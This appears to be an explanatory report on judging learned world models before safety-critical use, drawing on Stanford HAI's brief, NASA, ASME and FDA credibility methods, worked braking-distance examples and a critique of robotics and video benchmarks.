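# Judging world models before safety-critical use: benchmarks, measurement science and public investment

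## World models and what a deployment decision needs to know

A world model is an AI system that predicts how an environment will change when a person or a machine acts in it. Engineers use these predictions to steer robots, to train the software that drives vehicles and drones, and to test that software before it operates near people. In July 2026, Zhang, Wald and colleagues at Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) reviewed the technology for policymakers in *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*. They concluded that no existing benchmark (a standard test that yields comparable scores) gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging a world model before safety-critical use, where a failure can injure people. They asked for public investment in measurement science to close this gap.

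Developers, buyers and regulators each have to judge whether a model's predictions can be trusted for one stated use, a property engineers call credibility. A developer decides whether a robot that performed well in a learned environment is ready to operate outside it. A buyer decides whether to trust the developer's claims. Zhang and colleagues describe a public agency that wants a self-driving shuttle or an inspection drone. The agency needs simulation to check rare and dangerous situations that nobody can stage repeatedly on a real street, but the most useful simulator often belongs to the vendor, who alone knows the sensors and their weaknesses. Without access to that simulator or an independent substitute, the agency relies on the same firm to build the shuttle or drone and to vouch for it. A regulator decides how much real-world validation to require, however good the simulated results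 look.

One of the nine authors, Fei-Fei Li, is chief executive of World Labs, a company that builds world models. On 28 September 2026, World Labs announced in its *Research & Insights* that it is joining the chipmaker AMD. HAI has taken money from Nvidia and Google, which also build world models. The finding hardly helps these companies sell, since it is in effect a warning to their customers. A separate group has reached a related conclusion. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 163 works and found that few studies follow a prediction through to its physical consequence.

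### What a world model predicts

Let sₜ be the state of an environment at time t, meaning everything that matters to what happens next, and let aₜ be the action someone takes then. The real environment follows some law p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), which gives the probability of each possible next state. A world model is a learned approximation of that law, q(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ). It is action-conditioned, which means that changing the action should change the predicted distribution as it would change the real one.

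When a robot arm lifts a milk carton, the state includes the positions of the arm and carton, the weight of the milk and the friction of the cardboard. The action is a set of motor commands that close the gripper with a certain force and raise it. A good model might predict a nine-in-ten chance that the carton rises and a one-in-ten chance that it slips, and it should predict a higher chance of slipping if the grip is weaker. Engineers can feed each predicted state back into the model with another action to produce a rollout, which is a sequence of predicted states or images. The rollout's length, in steps or seconds, is the horizon.

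The robot never sees the full state. A camera shows the carton but not how much milk is in it. Wang and colleagues therefore define the model in two parts. An encoder turns the history of observations and actions, hₜ, into an internal state zₜ = e(hₜ), and a predictor gives a distribution over the next internal state, the next observation, the reward and any safety cost. They point out that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in a fact that determines whether an action is safe. For example, the difference between a full carton and an empty one may not matter until the arm swings the carton over somebody's hand.

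A policy is the rule or network that chooses the robot's actions, such as its grip force, from what it observes. The world model predicts what that force does to the carton. To check that prediction, a tester needs an intervention, which means setting an action or condition deliberately instead of observing cases where it happened to occur. Recordings of competent operators contain few weak grips. *World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model that has seen only one action in each situation can fit its data perfectly without distinguishing the results of any other action.

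Not all researchers use the term this way. In *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), a team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory found no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict, and proposed a definition based on compressing the physical world's state transitions under finite computing power. The functional definition is more useful for a safety decision because it is based on things a tester can set and measure.

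### Renderers, simulators and planners

*A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (Li, World Labs, 2026) sorts world models by what they output. A renderer outputs observations, usually video for people to watch. A simulator outputs state, meaning geometry, motion and material properties that a program can use in calculations. A planner takes an observation and a goal and outputs actions. For a cup on a table, a renderer draws the cup from a new angle, a simulator calculates what happens when something pushes it, and a planner outputs the hand movements needed to pick it up.

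The three functions call for different standards. An architect who wants a picture of a hospital wing needs it to look right. An engineer who trains a robot needs physical consistency, which means that predictions agree with physical laws and with one another. For example, liquid should not vanish when poured, and a cup that leaves the camera's view should still be there when the camera turns back. Li gives the example of a generated drone shot of a city whose buildings look flawless from above but lose their structure when someone tries to drive between them.

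The division has a weakness as a basis for safety rules, because it sorts outputs and one system can produce all of them. The Shanghai team's example is Nvidia's Cosmos 3, which generates video in one mode, predicts the effects of actions in another and proposes actions in a third. Zhang and colleagues accept that, as a result, developers can easily game or outgrow thresholds set for each category, so safeguards should depend on the context of deployment. The word "planner" also needs care, because in Li's sense it includes a network that maps camera images straight to motor commands. Such a network may predict nothing about the environment, in which case it is simply a policy.

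### Three uses and how each can cause harm

The effect of a wrong prediction depends on who or what acts on it. Wang and colleagues distinguish between planning with a world model, learning from experience it simulates, and using it to evaluate another system.

A world model used for planning runs as part of the working robot. The controller in *Back on Track* (2026) searches over candidate action sequences, predicts the result of each up to a fixed horizon, and executes only the first few actions of the best one. A monitor then takes control and calls the planner again if the robot is still in difficulty. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) gives a simple example in which an arm must bring its red tip to a target. The model generates a video for each candidate action, and the planner prefers the action whose video ends with the tip nearest the target. A video can look convincing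 in every frame and still show the tip ending up in the wrong place.

Search makes such errors worse. Suppose that an action a has true cost c(a) and that the model estimates it as c(a) + e(a). A planner that minimises the estimate tends to choose actions with a strongly negative e(a), whose cost the model understates most. Even if the errors cancel out over all possible actions, the model may still understate the cost of the action the robot takes. Unusual actions are particularly hazardous because they put the model out of distribution, in situations unlike its training data. The controller in *Back on Track* samples near the action that the ordinary policy would take, which reduces the planner's exploitation of model errors but does not eliminate it. Wang and colleagues illustrate the harm by imagining a robot approaching an obstacle hidden from its camera. The obstacle drops out of the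 model's internal state, the model predicts a clear path, and the planner takes it. By the time the sensors detect the obstacle again, the robot has no room to stop.

When a world model is used to train a policy, the model's errors affect the policy before deployment. The policy practises inside the model's rollouts, and reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns reward, adjusts it. This approach can work. *World4RL* (2025) reports a test on six tasks with a physical arm. For each task, the researchers recorded 50 human demonstrations, 50 attempts by an existing policy and 50 by a random one. They refined the policy entirely inside the world model and then ran it 20 times per task on the real arm, where it succeeded in 93.3% of attempts on average. They kept the starting scene fixed for each task, so the figure covers little of the variety of a kitchen or a warehouse.

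The danger is that training in a world model can reward actions that would fail in reality. If the model shows the carton rising after a weak grip, training makes the policy more likely to use a weak grip. *WoVR* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning on invented successes encourages a policy to exploit the model's systematic errors instead of making progress on the task. The finished policy keeps the behavior it learned this way, even if it no longer uses the world model. In that case, somebody investigating an accident would find no faulty prediction in the robot's logs.

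A world model used for evaluation stands in for the test track and issues no commands. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, tested Google's robot policies in a simulator based on the company's video model, Veo. Such tests can be open loop or closed loop. In open loop, the tester replays a fixed, recorded sequence of actions whatever the model predicts. In closed loop, the policy chooses each action from the model's latest prediction, so an early error changes what the policy does next. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes closed loop as the more realistic test, since small errors can accumulate until control breaks down.

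A flawed evaluator harms people when it leads someone to approve a machine that is not ready. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran the same policies in closed loop in seven world models and in a reference environment, either the real setup or a trusted simulator. In one example, a policy has to put cloth into a basket. When the basket is moved, the policy's success rate collapses in the reference environment, but the world model still predicts success. Across the scene changes they tested in one simulation of a two-armed robot, 95.2% of the models' responses understated how much the success rate changed.

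Optimism bias is researchers' term for the tendency to predict success where the real attempt fails. *MiraBench* (2026) includes the milk carton example, in which the recorded robot fails to lift the carton but the model generates a grasp and lift with no visible flaw. Xu and colleagues measured how often this happens by altering successful action sequences and executing the altered versions to see which failed. On one set of simulated tasks, a released model rated 79% of the 484 failures as likelier successes. On another set, it rated fewer than 3% of failures that way but also marked down 99.7% of the successes, so it could not tell good actions from bad on either set.

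Newer models improve on this. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports predicted success rates that were off by an average of 7.1 percentage points, compared with 12.9 for a baseline, with almost no overall tendency to overestimate success. But the models were given fixed action sequences, and the true outcomes came from a conventional simulator, so the result doesn't show how accurate the predictions would be when a policy reacts to the model's mistakes or when the robot is real.

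The worst arrangement is to use the same world model for both training and evaluation. Zhang and colleagues at Stanford give the example of a model that understates the risk of skidding in rain. A vehicle trained in that model learns to drive too fast on wet roads, then scores well when tested in it because the test contains the same mistake.

### Learned simulators and simulators built on equations

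Engineers tested machines in simulation long before world models existed, and those simulators were wrong in places too. The difference is that their builders could often write down where. Polack, Altché and colleagues (2018), in *Guaranteeing Consistency in a Motion Planning and Control Architecture*, used a very simple vehicle model which merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into another, like a bicycle. A few lines of trigonometry then give the car's path from its speed and steering angle. The equations leave out slipping and skidding. By comparing them with a much more detailed vehicle model on curves, the researchers found that the simple one holds as long as sideways acceleration stays below half the friction coefficient times gravity:

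V² / R < 0.5 μg

where V is speed, R the radius of the curve, μ the friction between tyre and road, and g the acceleration of gravity. On a curve of 50 metres' radius, with round values of 1 for a dry road and 0.5 for a wet one, the limit comes to about 56 and 40 kilometres per hour. Anyone can check before a run whether a planned manoeuvre respects it, and the researchers built the limit into their planner as a restriction on steering. Their evidence for the limit came from another simulation and not from a car, so it inherits whatever the detailed model gets wrong. Still, an assessor knows what to measure on a test track in order to challenge it.

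A learned simulator comes with no such inequality. Tran (2026), in *National Security and Policy Implications of World Models*, contrasts video games, whose engineers program gravity and collisions explicitly, with generative world models, where the corresponding behaviour is encoded in the network's weights as a by-product of training. The limits of validity then depend on what the training data covered and on how the network extrapolates beyond it. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) traces hallucinations through the encoder, the predictor and the decoder that draws the picture. Each learned from a finite set of situations and can fail outside it, and an error in an early stage grows in the later ones. The final image still looks fluent and plausible, so the error is not apparent from the output.

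Some researchers are trying to supply the missing limit. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* proposes a certificate computed from the model's error and from how well the training data covers the planner's choices, and reports that it separates good decisions from bad ones where video quality does not. The experiments cover simulated physics, robot arms and tabletop pushing, which are very different from driving a shuttle in traffic. Li said in Stanford HAI's *Why Governing World Models Is AI's Next Big Policy Challenge* (2026) that regulators must keep requiring rigorous field testing until such methods mature.

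### The assessor's questions

Average accuracy is the wrong place to start, because most errors do not matter and a few matter a great deal. Wang and colleagues call an error decision-critical if it changes a safety-relevant relation between plans, such as which plans are feasible or which action the system selects. A model can blur every leaf along a road without committing one, and commit one by shifting a pedestrian half a metre. They also warn that accurate predictions do not by themselves establish safe plans, and that a finite test without collisions does not show that the model represents every hazard. An assessor therefore has to connect the prediction to the decision, the decision to the machine's behaviour, and that behaviour to months of operation, by answering these questions in turn:

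1. What will people use the model for, under which operating conditions (places, weather, objects, speeds and people), and how large an error can that use tolerate?
2. Do the published benchmark scores have construct validity for this use, meaning that they measure the property on which it depends?
3. Do the predictions change correctly when the actions change, above all when a good action becomes a bad one?
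4. Are the predicted scenes physically consistent?
5. How quickly do the predictions deteriorate in unfamiliar conditions and over long horizons?
6. Do policies succeed and fail inside the model as they do in reality? A direct check is paired execution, in which the tester gives the model the starting state and actions of a recorded real run and compares the two outcomes.
7. How much real-world testing does the use still need once the model's results are in?
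8. Does the evidence justify approval, restriction or refusal, and what must the operator monitor afterwards?

Public bodies also have to decide who builds the shared tests and reference data, who pays for that work, and who keeps it independent of the firms whose models are tested, because a single buyer can seldom settle these questions.

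## Setting the claim, the operating conditions and the permitted error

A model can predict braking accurately on dry asphalt and badly on wet asphalt, so engineers validate it for a stated use rather than in general. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), which the US space agency wrote for its own projects, defines validation as the degree to which a model accurately represents the real world "from the perspective of the intended uses". In the accompanying handbook, NASA (2026) explains that every model is incomplete, partly because engineers never know the real system fully and partly because extra detail costs money and distracts from the analysis. What a model leaves out can be harmless in one use and dangerous in another.

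Zhang and colleagues want policymakers to judge world models in the same way, by whether the learned environment is valid for its intended use. Engineers already have a procedure for judging conventional simulators this way, and much of it applies to learned ones.

### Verification and validation

Take the public agency that wants a self-driving shuttle, and suppose that engineers have written a simple simulator of the shuttle braking in a straight line. On a level road, friction has to remove all of the shuttle's kinetic energy, ½mv². A friction force of μmg acting over a distance d removes μmgd. The mass m cancels out, which leaves the stopping distance:

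d = v² / (2μg)

Here v is the speed when the brakes take hold. As in the cornering limit above, μ is the coefficient of friction and g is gravitational acceleration, 9.81 m/s².

Verification checks that the program does what its developers intended, which here is to solve that equation. The program might advance in steps of a tenth of a second and treat the speed as constant within each step. The real shuttle slows down throughout the step, so the program slightly overestimates the distance it travels. The excess adds up to half the initial speed multiplied by the length of a step, or about 0.7 m at 50 km/h. With steps of a hundredth of a second, it falls to 7 cm. Developers can find this error without a road test by comparing the program's result with the exact answer from algebra.

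Validation checks the output against reality, which requires braking a real vehicle. If the program assumes μ = 0.5 but the wet road provides only 0.4, the equation gives 19.7 m but the shuttle needs 24.6 m. Debugging will not reveal this difference. Verification should still come first, because one error can partly cancel another. The program with the coarse steps predicts 20.4 m, which is closer to the true distance than the correct program's 19.7 m, so an engineer who skipped verification would prefer the faulty program.

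Engineers can also calibrate the simulator by adjusting μ until it reproduces a set of measured stops. Its agreement with those stops is then weak evidence of its accuracy. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews simulations of medical devices, reserves the word "validation" for comparison with data independent of the data that went into the model.

### From a question to the evidence it requires

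The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) set out a risk-based method in its standard V&V 40, *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018), which is still the current edition. Under this method, a model needs more credibility the more a decision relies on it and the worse the consequences if the decision is wrong. ASME wrote the standard for medical devices, but the responsible subcommittee considers it general enough for other fields.

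The FDA built on this standard in its final guidance for manufacturers, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023). FDA scientist Pras Pathmanathan explained the guidance's nine steps in a webinar of the same name (2024). He said V&V 40 implicitly assumes that engineers can check a model in planned, well-controlled laboratory tests. The FDA wanted a method that also covers models that can only be usefully compared with animals, patients or whole populations. The guidance's recommendations do not bind manufacturers.

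The first step is to state the question of interest, which should be narrow and about the real world. A manufacturer could ask whether an implant resists fatigue fracture under the worst radial load it is likely to meet, whereas "Is the device safe?" is too broad. For the shuttle, the agency could ask how far before a particular crossing the vehicle must start braking on a wet road at 50 km/h. "Is the simulator realistic?" would not qualify, because it is a question about the model.

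The manufacturer then defines the context of use, which is the model's role and scope in answering the question. This definition covers what the model represents, where its main inputs come from, which outputs matter, and what other evidence will help answer the question. In the implant example, engineers combine computed predictions with physical fatigue tests. The agency might combine predicted stopping distances with stops on a test track.

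The third step assesses model risk, which is the possibility that the model's results lead to a wrong decision and so to harm. It has two parts:

- Model influence is the weight of the model's results compared with other evidence. It is high if the agency relies on predictions alone, and lower if track tests also inform the answer.
- Decision consequence is the harm that would follow from a wrong answer, taking into account both how severe it is and how likely. A shuttle that stops 5 m late at a crossing can kill someone, whatever evidence led the agency to approve it.

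Neither part of model risk depends on how good the model is. The agency can therefore lower the risk by collecting other evidence, but not by buying a better simulator, which only makes it easier to meet the demands that follow from the risk.

In the next three steps, the manufacturer turns those demands into a plan before any testing. It first chooses its evidence from eight categories, which include checks of the code, calibration results, and validation against laboratory, animal or clinical data. The FDA recommends including some evidence on each of three things: the code, numerical error and agreement with reality. For each kind of evidence, the manufacturer then defines levels of rigour. A laboratory validation might use one test sample, several, or enough for statistical analysis, and a higher model risk justifies a higher level. Finally, the manufacturer explains why the planned evidence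 would be adequate, and the FDA encourages it to submit the whole plan for comment. Fixing the plan early makes it harder to choose a convenient pass mark after seeing the results.

In the last three steps, the manufacturer produces the evidence, judges again whether it supports the intended use, and writes a separate report on the model's credibility. A manufacturer that misses a goal can still argue that the evidence is sufficient, for instance by comparing the predictions with the relevant safety threshold.

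This flexibility is also the method's main weakness. Neither ASME nor the FDA provides a formula for turning the evidence into a credibility score, so two competent assessors could reach different verdicts on the same file. Brent Craven of the FDA acknowledged in the webinar that the justification is "somewhat subjective sometimes". One manufacturer asked whether simulation alone could support a device in the highest risk class. The FDA's Finn Donaldson replied that it could in theory, but would be quite challenging in practice because influence and consequence would both be at their maximum. Both would also be at their maximum if an agency approved a shuttle entirely on simulated driving.

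ASME has since published a worked case, *An Example of Assessing Computational Model Credibility* (2026), on the tibial tray, a part of an artificial knee that comes in many sizes. The model identifies the size most likely to fail, which is then used in a fatigue test. The agency could do the same by using the world model to find the most difficult stops and then running those stops on a track.

### How NASA's standard differs

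NASA wrote its standard partly in response to the investigation into the loss of the spacecraft Columbia in 2003. ASME later adapted several of its concepts for V&V 40. Both standards begin with the consequence of the decision and the influence of the model, a combination that NASA calls criticality. NASA's current version, NASA-STD-7009B, dates from March 2024 and contains 43 requirements.

That version separates two assessments that the previous one combined. The first covers the model's general capability, including where its data came from and how it was verified and validated. The second covers a particular set of results, including the inputs, the uncertainty and whether small changes in the inputs produce large changes in the answer. A braking model could do well in the first assessment and still give a bad answer because somebody entered last summer's friction values. NASA also expects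 analysts to report the qualifications of the people involved, whereas V&V 40 has no method for accounting for users' expertise.

NASA distinguishes between a model's limits and its domain of validation, which is useful for judging world models. The limits are the widest bounds within which the model produces results. The domain of validation is the region of inputs for which those results compare well with a trusted reference. Using the model outside that region is extrapolation, and NASA wants analysts to attach a caveat to any result that violates the model's assumptions or limits of operation. A video-generating world model can have very wide limits because it produces a plausible-looking picture for almost any input, but its domain of validation extends only as far as somebody has tested it.

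### What carries over to learned models

The FDA's device guidance excludes standalone machine-learning models. NASA's standard applies to all types of model, and its handbook's examples include regressions fitted to measurements. In January 2025 the FDA proposed a framework for AI models that support decisions about drugs. Orrick's *FDA Proposes Draft Guidance on Assessing the Credibility of AI Models* (2025) lists its seven steps, which again start with the question, the context of use and the model risk, followed by a plan, its execution, a report and a judgement of adequacy. The proposal was a draft and did not concern moving machines, but it shows that a regulator could keep most of the method without requiring known equations.

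The parts that do assume equations are mostly in verification and calibration:

| Part of the method | Simulator built on equations | Learned world model |
|---|---|---|
| Question, context of use, model risk | Follow from the decision | The same |
| Checking the code | Engineers compare the program with the written equations | Engineers can check units, timing and data handling, but have no equations for the learned behaviour |
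| Checking numerical error | Engineers shorten the time step and watch the result approach the exact solution | The rollout has no known exact solution to approach |
| Calibration | Engineers adjust a few physical quantities, such as friction | Training adjusts a very large number of weights, few of which have a physical meaning |
| Validation | Engineers compare predictions with independent measurements | The same, provided that the test data are truly independent of the training data |
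| Limits of use | Engineers derive them from assumptions and confirm them by testing | Engineers have to find them by testing |

As a result, more of the evidence for a learned model has to come from validation. If the braking equation holds at 30 and 50 km/h, an engineer has a physical reason to trust it at 40. There is no such reason to trust a learned model between tested conditions, so its tests need to be closer together and to cover combinations of conditions.

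It is also harder to keep the test data independent of the training data, because a vendor may train its model on recordings from the same vehicles that supply the test. Holding back entire days and streets is a more demanding test than holding back every tenth image, which achieves little because neighbouring images from one drive are almost identical. NASA expects teams to renew their records whenever the model or the real system changes, and retraining changes the model even if the vendor keeps the product's name.

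Some simulators combine both approaches, for example by using a learned model to generate pedestrians and camera images and ordinary equations to calculate braking. For these hybrids, the FDA recommends separating the components as far as possible and assessing each by the appropriate method. A buyer has good reason to prefer this design, because an engineer can inspect the equations behind the claim about stopping distance. If a single network generates the entire scene, the buyer has to test the braking through the network's outputs.

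### Deriving the permitted error from the use

None of these documents specifies how accurate a shuttle simulator must be, but the agency can work this out from the harm it wants to prevent. Suppose it will use the world model to decide where the shuttle must start braking for a crossing. At 50 km/h, the stopping distance is about 14.0 m if the friction coefficient μ is 0.7, as it might be on a dry road, and 24.6 m if μ is 0.4, as it might be on a wet one. A model that uses 0.5 for the wet road predicts 19.7 m, which is about 4.9 m too short. The real shuttle would still be moving at about 22 km/h at the point where the model predicts it will stop.

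The agency might plan for the shuttle to stop 2 m before the crossing and reserve 1 m of this margin for worn brakes and errors in the map. The model's prediction can then be at most 1 m too short. Stopping distance is inversely proportional to friction, so a small percentage error in one produces about the same percentage error in the other:

Δd / d ≈ −Δμ / μ

One metre is about 4% of 24.6 m, so the model has to estimate μ to within about 4%. For a true value of 0.4, the estimate must fall between roughly 0.384 and 0.417. The assumed value of 0.5 is 25% too high.

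The 4% limit applies only to this use. At 30 km/h on the same wet road, the shuttle stops in 8.8 m, and the model could overestimate friction by nearly 13% before its predicted stopping distance was a metre too short. The 4% also assumes that the model's only error is in friction. If the shuttle is travelling at 51 km/h when the model predicts 50, that error alone adds about a metre to the stopping distance. If the brakes take a tenth of a second longer to respond than the model predicts, the shuttle travels another 1.4 m. An agency that reserves half a metre for errors in speed and timing has to know the friction to within 2%.

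A learned model may have no friction setting to inspect, but a tester can calculate the value it implies. The tester starts a rollout at 50 km/h on a wet road, measures how far the shuttle travels in the generated scene before it stops, and solves the same equation for μ:

μ = v² / (2gd)

A generated stop of 19.7 m implies a friction of 0.5, which the tester can compare with a measurement on the actual road.

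Sometimes no model can meet the error limit. Two wet roads with friction coefficients of 0.4 and 0.5 may look identical to a camera. A model that receives only images has to make the same prediction for both, but the real stopping distances at 50 km/h differ by 4.9 m, so the prediction is wrong by at least 2.5 m on one road. More training cannot solve this. The agency can have the friction measured and given to the model, or lower the speed. At 20 km/h the two distances differ by only 0.8 m, so one prediction can be close enough for both roads.

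### A claim that a test can refute

No test can refute a vendor's claim that a simulator is "validated for wet-weather driving", because the claim specifies no road, speed or permitted error. A useful claim specifies all three and limits the error in both directions. Underestimating the stopping distance endangers people. Overestimating it only makes the shuttle brake early, but without a limit on overestimates, a model that always predicted 200 m would satisfy the claim.

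The claim also has to rule out overlap between training and testing, including the case where the shuttle's policy has learned to drive in the model that now judges it. Vehicle rules on virtual testing may impose further conditions. For the crossing, the agency and the vendor could agree on this text:

> Version 3.2 of the world model predicts where the shuttle comes to rest when it brakes fully for the Mill Street crossing. The model receives camera images, the shuttle's speed, the brake commands and a friction value the operator measured that day. The claim covers level asphalt, wet or dry, with friction between 0.4 and 0.7, at speeds of 20 to 50 km/h, in daylight, with up to 12 passengers. It excludes ice, snow and standing water. In every stop under these conditions, the shuttle comes to rest no more than 1 m beyond the predicted point and no more than 3 m before it. The agency will use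 the predictions only to decide where braking must begin, and will repeat the longest predicted stops on a test track. The agency chooses the test stops. The vendor has not used any of them to train the world model and has not trained the shuttle's policy in that model. A single stop outside either limit refutes the claim. If anyone changes the model's weights, the tyres or the brakes, the claim lapses until the agency has repeated the test.

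## Reading existing benchmark scores

A vendor trying to sell the agency a shuttle is more likely to bring published benchmark scores than measurements of stops at Mill Street. These scores come from tests with very different purposes, and in many of them no machine acts. Before comparing scores, an assessor needs to know what input the model received, what the testers scored, who or what judged the result, and whether anyone carried out an action.

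### What the main benchmarks score

VBench (2023) tests video generators. Each generator turns a text prompt into a clip, and software rates the clip on 16 dimensions of quality. Zhang and colleagues note that these dimensions cover visual quality, agreement with the prompt and smoothness over time, but not whether the scene obeys physical laws, which newer benchmarks such as VideoPhy try to test. WorldScore (2025) tests whether a model can generate a scene with a requested layout and keep it consistent while the camera moves along a requested path. Fei-Fei Li and Jiajun Wu, who co-wrote the Stanford brief, also helped to create WorldScore, so their judgment that no existing benchmark is adequate includes their own work.

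*WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined video ratings with three tests of how useful a model is to a robot. Three months later, *WorldArena 2.0* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) added touch, policy training inside the model and a physical robot.

LIBERO (2023) scores policies, not world models. A policy controls a robot arm in a conventional simulator, which checks whether the arm has completed the task. LIBERO results appear in papers on world models because researchers train a policy inside a world model and then test it on LIBERO.

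| Benchmark | Input | What testers score | Judge | Executed actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VBench | Text prompts | Look of the video, agreement with the prompt, smoothness | Software | None |
| WorldScore | Scene descriptions, layouts and camera paths | Control, consistency and quality of the generated scene | Software | None |
| WorldArena, video tests | An opening image and an instruction | 16 properties of the video | Software, including AI models that interpret video; people in a separate study | None |
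| WorldArena, robot tests | The same, or a policy's actions | Value of generated training data, agreement with a simulator about policies, success of plans | A simulator; an AI model for policies run inside the world model | Yes, in a simulator |
| WorldArena 2.0 | Adds touch readings | Adds predicted touch and the success of policies trained inside the model | Mainly simulators and physical trials | Yes, in simulators and on a two-armed robot |
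| LIBERO | Camera images and an instruction | Whether a policy completes the task | A simulator | Yes, in a simulator, with no world model taking part |

### WorldArena's design and findings

Shang and colleagues tested 14 models on data from RoboTwin 2.0, which simulates two-armed robots in 50 scenarios. Their 16 video metrics fall into six groups: visual quality, motion, consistency of content, physics, three-dimensional accuracy and controllability. Four of the metrics compare the generated video with the recorded one on overall similarity, the path of the robot's arm, the depth of the scene and the meaning of an automatically generated description. A tester can calculate most of the others without knowing what happened in the recording.

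Assessors are most likely to misread the "action following" metric. Software writes three different instructions for the same opening image, and the model generates a video for each. The score rises with the average difference between the videos. This penalises a model that ignores its instructions, but a model that generates three different wrong videos scores well.

The headline figure, EWMScore, is the plain average of the 16 metrics after scaling each to run from 0 to 100:

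EWMScore = (m₁ + m₂ + … + m₁₆) / 16

If a model scored 80 on every metric and its score for the arm's path fell to zero, its EWMScore would still be 75. EWMScore also excludes the results of the three robot tests. Shang and colleagues had 70 people rate or compare 3,500 videos, and report that EWMScore agrees closely with those people's judgements, which supports it as a measure of how people rate the videos.

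The first robot test uses the world model to generate training data. A second network infers the actions that would produce the generated videos, and the testers measure how much a policy improves when they add the videos and actions to its training. In the second test, policies of differing ability act inside the world model, and the testers compare their success rates with those in RoboTwin. In the third, the world model plans a task from an instruction and an opening image, the second network converts the plan into actions, and the simulator executes them. Shang and colleagues call this closed-loop, although in their description the opening image is the only one the planner uses. An assessor should therefore check what the term means in each paper.

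They mainly found a significant gap between how good the videos look and how useful the models are to robots, which they interpret as a sign that visual quality is not yet high enough to support robot tasks. Visual metrics may also measure the wrong thing, in which case higher scores would not close the gap. The results of Jin and colleagues are relevant to this question. They extended three video models to predict the images that a touch sensor produces, then used each model to control a simulated robot. For comparison, they included ACT, a policy that acts without predicting video. Two standard metrics rate the predicted touch images. PSNR measures error pixel by pixel, and SSIM compares local patterns of light and dark. Higher scores are better on both.

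| System | Average success | Lift a bottle | Insert an HDMI plug | SSIM | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.2 | 50% | 0% | 100% | 0.746 | 21.26 |
| Vidar | 35% | 0% | 70% | 0.278 | 13.97 |
| Genie Envisioner | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.456 | 13.36 |
| ACT | 50% | 80% | 20% | – | – |

Genie Envisioner scores higher than Vidar on SSIM for touch prediction, but it never inserted the plug, while Vidar inserted it in 70% of attempts. Jin and colleagues conclude that such metrics do not reliably track control performance. Their evidence is stronger against SSIM than against PSNR, which ranks the three models in the same order as their success rates with the plug. Three models are too few to establish whether either metric tracks control, and neither metric's scores indicated that all three would fail to lift the bottle.

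A robot's success also depends on the network that converts predictions into actions. To separate the two, Jin and colleagues gave this network the true future images in another task, which amounts to a perfect prediction. The robot succeeded in 66% of attempts, compared with 32% when it had no future images and 33% when the images were in shuffled order. Even with perfect predictions, the robot failed about a third of the time. A buyer who sees only the final success rate cannot tell which component caused the failures.

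Physical trials were harder still. Adding touch to another model raised its average success rate on two tasks, grasping a chip and wiping a table, from 17.5% to 37.5%, but it still failed more often than it succeeded.

### What 160 benchmarks cover

WorldArena is unusual among tests of world models because a simulated robot acts on the model's prediction. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 160 benchmarks for robots, other embodied agents and world models, published between 2017 and 2026. It classifies 113 as closed-loop and 43 as open-loop. The other four, WorldSimBench, World-in-World, RoboWM-Bench and WorldArena, convert a prediction into executed actions and score the outcome.

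All 113 closed-loop benchmarks in the survey by Jena and colleagues are in its categories for policies and embodied agents, so the figure is not a count of closed-loop tests of world models. The survey calls a benchmark closed-loop if a policy acts in an environment that responds. That environment is usually a conventional simulator, although one of the benchmarks, DriveArena, uses a generative driving simulator. All 34 benchmarks in the category for world models and video generation are open-loop, which in this survey means that testers score a prediction without acting on it. Many of the 34 give the model only text, never a motor command.

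Only nine of the survey's 160 entries mainly test counterfactual ability, which is the ability to work out what would have happened if something had been different, for example if the shuttle had braked half a second later. Seven of the nine are open-loop. CLEVRER, for instance, uses questions about videos of colliding objects. A model can answer such questions correctly and still wrongly predict what a robot's next command will do.

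Jena and colleagues catalogued only benchmarks with a way of scoring behaviour or predictions, excluding individual models, datasets without a scoring procedure and simulators without tasks. They searched the web and checked each candidate's title, first author, year and identifier. Those details are more reliable than the survey's classifications. The survey lists nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset as closed-loop, although both are collections of recorded drives, in which a policy cannot change what happens next. It also lists NAVSIM as closed-loop, although NAVSIM's title describes it as non-reactive.

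The count of four is also too low, because it omits MiraBench, WorldFailBench and WoW-World-Eval, which Shang and colleagues credit with testing a model's plans. Jena and colleagues acknowledge that their search favours recent work in English on one preprint server. The totals are therefore approximate, but reclassifying a few benchmarks would not change the overall finding that most tests of world models assess only predictions.

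In their survey, Jena and colleagues asked whether a robot that uses a world model does better than one whose policy maps observations straight to actions. They credit 11 benchmarks with an explicit comparison, which by their rule requires running both kinds of policy under the same procedure. Yet at least five of these are open-loop tests of reasoning, in which no policy runs. A vendor claiming that a world model makes its shuttle safer than a competitor's simpler system therefore has very little published evidence to draw on.

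### Why a high score cannot certify a model

A score is evidence for a safety decision only if the test has construct validity for that decision. PSNR shows how a precise and repeatable measurement can lack it. For pixel values between 0 and 1,

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(1 / MSE)

where MSE is the mean squared error over all pixels. Suppose that a model predicts a street scene of one million pixels perfectly, except that it erases a pedestrian who occupies 2,000 of them, and that the pixels there are wrong by 0.3. The MSE is 2,000 × 0.3² / 1,000,000 = 0.00018, which gives a PSNR of 37.4. A second model keeps the pedestrian but makes the whole picture too bright by 0.05. Its MSE is 0.0025 and its PSNR only 26.0. The metric prefers the model that would let a shuttle drive into somebody.

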